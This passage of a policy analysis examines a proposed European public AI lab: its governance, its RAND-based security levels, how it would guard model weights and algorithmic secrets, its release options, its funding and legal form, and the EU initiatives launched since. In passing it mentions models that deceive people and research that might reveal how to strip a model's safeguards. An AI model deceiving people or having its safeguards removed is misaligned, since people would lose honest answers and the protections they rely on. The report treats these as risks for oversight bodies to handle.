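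The Responsible Governance Plan is more unusual, because its triggers would change the organisation itself. If releasing a model became a very high-stakes decision, the lab might add a new body to review it. If the lab's work became extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, it might introduce security clearances, stricter vetting and more central control. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that it is better to agree on such changes in advance, because they would otherwise happen under tremendous pressure. Planning ahead also lets the lab start with light rules, without guessing how much oversight it will need in ten years.

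The idea is good but unfinished. The blueprint proposes no specific triggers and does not say who would decide that the lab had reached one. It requires the Executive Director's approval for the plan in one passage but gives the governments alone the final say in another. The second version is much safer, because the plan may have to limit the Executive Director's own powers.

### How secure is secure enough?

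The Centre uses a security scale from the American think tank RAND. In a report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should withstand. The table follows the summary by Juijn and colleagues, which describes the classes by rough budgets.

| Attacker class | Rough budget | Level needed | What that level can probably stop | Place in the lab |
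|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | SL1 | Amateurs | Lower tier |
| OC2 | $10,000 | SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attacks | Lower tier |
| OC3 | $1 million | SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Upper tier |
| OC4 | $10 million | SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Upper tier |
| OC5 | $1 billion | SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the same powers | Possible later |

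Most research would happen in the lower tier, where companies could take part. The upper tier would hold models that exceed the lab's risk thresholds, some defensive technology, and a unit called RAID (Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure). RAID would test advanced models, collect reports of AI-related incidents and pass them to the right authority. For example, it might forward a report of an AI-assisted cyberattack to the EU's cybersecurity agency but keep responsibility for problems specific to AI, such as models that deceive people.

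Juijn and colleagues want RAID to be independent of regulators, so that companies will not fear punishment for reporting. But they overlook that RAID would belong to a competitor, and a company that found a dangerous flaw in its own model might prefer to report it elsewhere. The blueprint's account of the lab's boards and directors does not mention RAID. RAID would probably work better as a separate body.

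The security plan also has a gap. Juijn and colleagues expect a lab costing billions to attract attackers of class OC3 to OC4, but their immediate priority for protecting models and algorithms is SL3, which by their own table stops only the weaker of these two classes. They ask for SL4 only for personnel, with integrity tests for employees and an advanced programme against insider threats. This helps against bribery and infiltration, but a state can also get in by other routes. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, eight of which are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A lab built only to SL3 could be vulnerable to some of these eight.

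Starting at SL3 is defensible because a new lab has little worth stealing. Leading AI companies are also at roughly SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5, the highest level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

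The lab risks raising its security level too late. The Institute for Security and Technology wants American companies to be ready to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The lab could do the same by designing its buildings and hiring procedures for a higher level than it needs at first. That would cost extra, and the Centre's €31.5 billion estimate has no separate line for security.

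### Secrets that people carry in their heads

Model weights are large files that a lab can keep on a few guarded machines, but a new training method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to such ideas and lists 44 ways to steal them. It cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance in language models about every eight months. Someone who steals the ideas behind several years of this progress can save a great deal of money.

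This matters more for the proposed lab than for most companies, because its strategy is to find methods that others have neglected, so its ideas might be worth more than its models.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, meaning each person learns only what their job requires. At the lower levels this is ordinary good practice. At the two highest, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare and need government help, so government ownership would give the lab an advantage.

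The lab's own culture would be a harder security problem. Petropoulos and colleagues want sharing to be the default, and they would treat hiding information without a clear security reason as grounds for ending a programme. ARPA-style directors are supposed to talk to anyone who can help. Systems engineers would be the greatest risk because their job is to know what every programme is doing, so a spy who recruited one could learn about all of them.

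The two tiers reduce the conflict by keeping most secrets from most partners, but a project may produce results too sensitive for the tier it started in. An open interpretability programme, for example, might discover how to remove a model's safeguards. Even if the lab immediately moved the work to the upper tier, a dozen universities would already know the method. The lab could limit the damage by reviewing tier assignments at every checkpoint and giving systems engineers separate areas, with only a few cleared people covering the upper tier. This would slow research and lead to fewer of the chance connections that systems engineers are there to make.

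Secrecy may also deter some recruits. In 1946 Fermi offered Amaldi a professorship in Chicago. Amaldi was shocked by the secrecy around Fermi's work and turned the offer down, according to Seifert. Some of today's researchers would feel the same, although those who already work for secretive AI companies might hardly notice the difference.

### Releasing the models

Petropoulos and colleagues propose three ways to release the lab's most advanced models, depending on the danger. By default, the lab would publish the weights so that small companies could build on them for free. If a model were too dangerous for that, the lab would license the weights to qualified companies in return for programme funding. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and let customers use the models only through its own servers, with a new product team to run the service. The Scaling and Deployment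 Board would advise on these choices, and the governments would approve the important ones.

Licensing is the least secure of these arrangements. Each licensee is another place from which a model's weights could be stolen, and thieves who have the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Partners who receive only access can also be a security risk. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. If the lab judged a model too dangerous to publish, it would have to hold each licensee to its own security level, and few European companies could meet SL4. The lab's own service looks like the better choice for the cyber-defence tool. Hospitals could send in their software for checking, and the lab could refuse anyone who seemed to be looking for weaknesses in other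 people's software.

The three stages also give the lab a financial incentive to restrict its models. Open models would earn nothing directly, licensed models would help pay for research, and Petropoulos and colleagues think the lab's own service might earn more than its programmes cost, leaving a surplus for member countries to share. The governments that approved each release would therefore profit from finding a model too dangerous to give away. An honest risk assessment might often reach the same conclusion, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the governments were acting for safety or for money. The lab could make its decisions more believable by publishing the Scaling and Deployment Board's advice before the governments vote, with only the dangerous details removed.

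## How the lab would be founded, and what Europe has set up since

### Who would pay

The lab would need most of its money before it had anything to sell. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore want firm funding commitments at the start, so that its leaders can order chips, award grants and hire people with confidence.

Most of the founding money would have to come from the EU budget and from member governments. The EU could redirect some money within its current seven-year budget, which runs until 2027, and would have much more freedom in the next one. A country that hosted a data centre or the research hub might itself pay for the infrastructure. Companies could also invest early. Data-centre operators might offer good long-term prices in return for government business, and chip or drug makers might pay for access to computing secure enough for their own secrets.

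Later income would come from companies that fund particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property, from licences, and from renting out spare computing power. Petropoulos and colleagues advise the lab to estimate this income conservatively, and a rough calculation supports their advice. If the lab rented out a tenth of its 400,000 AI chips (two in each superchip) all year at an assumed €2 per chip-hour, it would earn about €700 million, roughly a tenth of its yearly cost after the founding period.

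Licence income is also uncertain. Under the funding chapter's recommendations, the lab would license its closed models to trusted companies and not serve customers itself. This conflicts with the plan to keep the most dangerous models on the lab's own servers. Those may well be the most capable models, which companies would pay most for, so the lab could not count on licence fees from them.

Petropoulos and colleagues defend the total of €30–35 billion by comparing it with an estimate from the European Parliament's research service that Europe needs €34–114 billion of public money a year to become competitive in digital technology. Over three years, the lab would cost €10–12 billion a year, between a tenth and a third of the estimated need. This is a large share for one institution, especially one that expects most of its programmes to fail.

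Governments could also borrow the money jointly, as they did in 2020 when the EU agreed to raise up to €750 billion for recovery from the pandemic. Joint debt would spare national budgets at first and postpone the dispute over how much each country pays. But the 2020 plan needed the approval of every member state, and several governments agreed to it only as a one-off. Long-term debt is also a poor fit for the lab's AI chips, which would last about four years. The EU will be repaying its pandemic loans until 2058, and on a similar schedule taxpayers could still be paying for the first chips decades after the lab had scrapped them. Borrowing makes more sense for buildings and power supplies, which last longer.

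### A regulation instead of a treaty

Petropoulos and colleagues derive seven legal requirements from their design. The lab must be able to:

- hire flexibly and pay enough to attract the best people
- take money from the EU, member countries and companies
- sell products as well as do research
- share income and other benefits among its contributors
- work with companies but stay under public control
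- admit like-minded countries outside the EU as full members
- start work soon after the formal proposal.

The Centre asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six existing institutions against these needs. CERN and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, are based on treaties. Three others are based on EU law: the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists; EuroHPC, which buys and runs public supercomputers; and the European Research Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for facilities that several countries share. The sixth, the Belgian chip research centre Imec, is a national non-profit.

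The Good Lobby preferred a Joint Undertaking, the legal form EuroHPC has. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to set up such bodies to carry out its research programmes. They can combine public and private money and pursue commercial uses. The Commission proposes a Joint Undertaking and the Council, where national governments meet, creates it by regulation, without ratification by national parliaments. A treaty body would need ratification in every member country, which is the main reason Petropoulos and colleagues reject the CERN model.

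The Centre for Future Generations rejects the European Research Council's structure because it cannot act as a legal entity or do joint research with companies. The Centre does not explain its objection to the research infrastructure consortium, which is probably that EU law allows such a consortium only limited commercial activity. Imec's form is harder to dismiss because a national non-profit can set its own salaries and start quickly, though other governments might not want to put billions into an institution under one country's law.

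The Joint Undertaking is also weak on public control. Petropoulos and colleagues want to avoid capture by private interests, and the article they cite on this danger, from the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, is about corporate influence over Joint Undertakings themselves. Denying companies a vote on the board would reduce the risk, but companies that paid for a programme would still have influence over it.

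### How well EuroHPC did

EuroHPC is the Centre's main evidence that a Joint Undertaking can move fast. Petropoulos and colleagues write that it became operational 10 months after its proposal. That is about right for its legal creation, since the Commission proposed it in January 2018 and it was legally established that autumn. But the Commission ran EuroHPC until it became autonomous in September 2020, and DW, the German broadcaster, gives 2020 as the launch date. EuroHPC therefore took about 32 months to become independent. That is still faster than CERN's almost five years, but at that pace the lab would spend most of its three-year founding period waiting for independence. The Commission could place orders for the lab in the meantime, as it did for EuroHPC, but the lab would then begin under the bureaucracy it was supposed to escape.

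Hiring went worse. The European Court of Auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023, after recruiting 21 that year. Petropoulos and colleagues blame unclear governance, but in the auditors' passage they quote, EuroHPC attributes the problem to a shortage of administrative staff and difficulty finding rare specialists. The lab would need 3,000 people, many with skills much rarer than supercomputing expertise.

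Pay would be the biggest obstacle. Petropoulos and colleagues say EuroHPC adopted its restrictive employment conditions voluntarily, but the Council regulation they link to applies the EU's ordinary staff rules to all EuroHPC staff. The lab's budget is based on an average of €500,000 per person per year, far above the top of the EU's civil service pay scale, so the founders would have to persuade the Council to exempt the lab from those rules. Without an exemption, the lab would lose the flexibility that was a main argument for a Joint Undertaking.

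The blueprint would put member countries in charge of the lab, which EuroHPC's voting rules would not do. The EU holds half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, and the Commission casts them together, so no decision that needs a supermajority can pass without it. Nothing in Article 187 prevents the Council from writing the blueprint's rules for a new body. But the Commission would probably want influence in proportion to the EU's contribution, so a lab that relied heavily on the EU budget would be harder to keep under its member countries' control.

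EuroHPC falls furthest short on the requirement to offer non-EU countries full membership. The UK belongs to EuroHPC because it is associated with Horizon Europe. Under the EuroHPC regulation, researchers and companies from such a country can take part in an activity only if their country is associated with a related programme. Canada has joined only one part of Horizon Europe. Unless the new regulation changed this rule, the UK or Canada could therefore be a founder with a seat on the lab's board while its universities were excluded from some of the lab's programmes.

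Profit-sharing looks possible but not automatic. Under the regulation that governs most Joint Undertakings, members receive no surplus unless the governing board decides otherwise. This default would suit the lab because it would weaken the governments' incentive to keep models closed to earn income.

### Who could join

The founders would be the EU countries, the other members of the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Petropoulos and colleagues chose the last three partly for their research centres in London, Zurich and Toronto and partly for their money. They also admire the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which they describe as a start-up within government that hired technical experts quickly while the EU's AI Office struggled to. They expect founders from outside the EU to show later applicants that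 the admission rules work.

Full members would vote and have access to work in the upper security tier. Partial members would pay much less and take part only in less sensitive research and products. Both kinds of member would have to meet criteria set in advance, which might include democracy, human rights and the rule of law. A company from a full member country could still lose access if it had worrying ties to an untrusted government. A university from a non-member country could join a particular programme under strict security.

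If every proposed founder joined, 33 governments would have access to the upper tier. That is many governments to trust with models the lab considers too dangerous to publish, because a spy would need to recruit someone in only one of them. The lab could limit what a spy would learn by giving each government only the information it needed to vote on a particular decision.

A country that wanted to join later would first find a sponsor among the existing members. The sponsor would handle the negotiations, and then all members would vote. Petropoulos and colleagues borrow this process from the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact that includes Singapore. Strategic decisions, including changes to the membership rules, could need a supermajority of all full members and another of the founders. That would prevent newcomers from outvoting the founders on the lab's mission. Some countries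 might find this hard to accept if they paid as much as a founder.

A member that broke the rules could lose its vote temporarily, then its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership. The most serious offences would be passing on technology without permission and deliberately obstructing the lab's mission. Petropoulos and colleagues want these rules in the founding documents because older institutions often lack them, and they cite Russia's veto at the United Nations as a warning.

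The rules would be awkward to apply to an EU country. After losing its vote in the lab, it would still pay for the lab through the EU budget and vote in the Council on any change to the lab's regulation. Admission poses a similar problem, because the blueprint makes all EU countries founders but suggests strict standards on the rule of law for full members, and the EU has had long disputes with some of its own members on that subject.

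### RAISE and the gigafactories

The Commission has pursued some of the parts separately rather than proposing one lab like this. The Centre has changed its advice as each part appeared.

One part was RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Commission presented as a step towards the research council von der Leyen had promised. In its 2025 *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations asked for RAISE to become the blueprint's research hub, with a central team, ARPA-style programmes across Europe and independence from the Commission, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking. RAISE would be the main user of the public share of Europe's new AI computing centres. Until those were ready, it could begin on smaller machines and rented cloud services. The proposal was a sensible way to get a lab without waiting for the full €30 billion.

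The initiative the Commission launched under that name in October 2026 was much more modest. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), companies and foundations can pledge AI models, computing time, data, software licences or training to European researchers. The first contributors include Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Scientists may find this very useful, but it gives them other people's tools, and two of the donors are American companies of the kind the Centre wants Europe to depend on less.

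The AI gigafactories come much closer to the blueprint in scale. These are large computing centres for training and running AI models, and the EU opened bidding for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. Under the plan, the EU and its member states would provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, with EuroHPC collecting and distributing the funds, as DW reports. The EU would give each of the four smaller centres up to €100 million in a first phase and €400 million in a second, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. The three larger ones could each receive twice as much. The EU would therefore contribute at most €5 billion, including €1 billion in the first phase. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, also put the money committed so far at about €1 billion.

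The smaller centres would have 25,000 to 75,000 specialised chips each and the larger ones 40,000 to 100,000, according to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, describes 100,000 as the minimum for the larger centres in the second phase. If consortia built all seven at these second-phase sizes, Europe would have 600,000 chips, 50% more than the lab's 400,000. A large gigafactory would also have more chips than any one of the lab's campuses if the lab split its chips evenly among five. Juijn and colleagues complained in 2024 that all eight EuroHPC supercomputers together had only about 32,000 AI chips, most of them old. The gigafactories would largely fix this if the private money arrives.

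But Europe would not have the lab. The European Commission calls the gigafactories "private-led" and intends them for companies, researchers and public bodies in general. Their owners will need paying customers, and no research director will be able to reserve a whole site for an unusual idea with a 10% chance of working. The chips will also be largely American, since AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent to supply them. Bids were due by 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027.

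### From the Frontier AI Initiative to EFAI

France, Germany and the Commission had meanwhile announced a Frontier AI Initiative, a public-private non-profit that would develop new kinds of advanced models. They wanted it to be the best-funded AI non-profit in the world and planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* welcomed the plan, especially its non-profit form, which would shield researchers from commercial pressure to release models early. It proposed that the gigafactories supply computing power, RAISE coordinate existing research, and the new body do the sensitive work that needs an in-house team. The Centre now hoped its hub would be part of the Frontier AI Initiative instead of RAISE.

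It attached five conditions:

- a precise mission centred on models that people can understand and control
- a workable way to share money, data and computing power among the partners
- strong security for sensitive research
- a leader with both scientific and political skill
- a board that does not need consensus for every decision.

All five repeat advice from the blueprint, but without its price. The Centre no longer asked for €30 billion or for 200,000 superchips.

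On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris, together with the Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit research lab for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities. These criteria are almost the same as the blueprint's test for choosing programmes. EFAI has the same non-profit form as the Frontier AI Initiative and includes all three of its sponsors, so it may well be the same project with a new name and more countries, though these similarities alone do not prove it. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

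EFAI will begin with more than €1 billion. Its private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. If the full €1 billion or so also has to cover five years, the lab will have a little over €200 million a year, compared with at least €10 billion a year in the blueprint. The Centre cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models.

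The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. GPUs are the chips that do most AI work, and this is equal to about 11,400 of them running constantly. At the 80% use assumed in the Centre's budget, the lab's 400,000 chips would provide 2.8 billion hours a year, 28 times as much. The exact ratio of computing power depends on which chips the countries offer.

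This is too little to keep up with the largest companies but plenty for serious research. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours. EFAI could do about 35 runs of that size a year. But its hours will come from public machines that may be in several countries. If EFAI gets those hours in small pieces, it can run many experiments but will struggle to scale up the one that works. Juijn and colleagues wanted to solve this problem by putting the chips on a few campuses.

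The emphasis on open science is also in tension with the Centre's third condition. An open lab can more easily recruit academics and share its results with European start-ups, but it will need rules for keeping any dangerous discoveries secret.

EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that was not among The Good Lobby's six examples. Three or more EU countries can apply for an EDIC, and the Commission approves it, so a small group can start without a Council regulation. The Commission has promised to speed up the approval. For seven countries that want to start quickly, an EDIC is probably a better choice than a Joint Undertaking. ALT-EDIC, the language-model project the Centre criticised as too small, is also an EDIC, so the legal form alone will not bring in more money.

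### Has Europe built a CERN for AI?

Von der Leyen told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission later described the gigafactories and its science programme as similar to one. Hoos and Irgens see no trace of the CERN model in either plan, and they consider the science programme largely a bundle of grant calls under Horizon Europe. They think CERN succeeded because it has a treaty, purely public funding that lasts for decades, independence from any one government or company, a scientific and a political delegate from each country, and a single site from which visiting scientists take their knowledge home.

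They are right about the gigafactories, which rent out computing power. The Commission could reasonably answer that European companies need computing power now and that a treaty would take years. That is a good reason to build gigafactories, but it doesn't make them comparable to CERN.

The blueprint would also fail much of this test. It has no treaty, it accepts private money, and its board has one political delegate per country but no scientific one. It would, however, gather researchers in one place, as CERN does. Hoos and Irgens would presumably object even more to EFAI's funding, since most of its cash so far comes from companies. But the public contribution also includes promised computing time, which at an assumed €2 per GPU-hour would be worth €1 billion over five years, more than the private partners are giving.

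The table compares the blueprint with what Europe had announced by early December 2026.

| | The blueprint | RAISE | AI gigafactories | Frontier AI Initiative | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and its uses | AI tools for scientists | Computing power for many users | New, more reliable frontier models | Long-term research beyond today's language models |
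| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | Grants, and pledges in kind | About €30 billion planned, two-thirds private | Meant to be the best-funded AI non-profit | Over €1 billion, including €800 million private |
| Computing power | 400,000 chips on one to five campuses | Donated time | Up to about 600,000 chips on seven sites | Gigafactories, as the Centre advised | Equal to about 11,400 chips running constantly |
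| Who does the research | In-house and outside teams | Scientists at existing institutions | The customers | In-house teams, as the Centre advised | A dedicated lab |
| Legal form | Joint Undertaking | Commission initiative | Private-led consortia, with funds run by EuroHPC | Public-private non-profit | Non-profit, planned as an EDIC |
| Countries | EU, EEA, UK, Switzerland, Canada | EU-wide | 18 EU countries in the joint procurement | France and Germany, open to others | Seven EU countries |
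| Stage | Proposal | Collecting pledges | Winners due by early 2027 | Possibly continued as EFAI | Launched, with work to start in 2027 |
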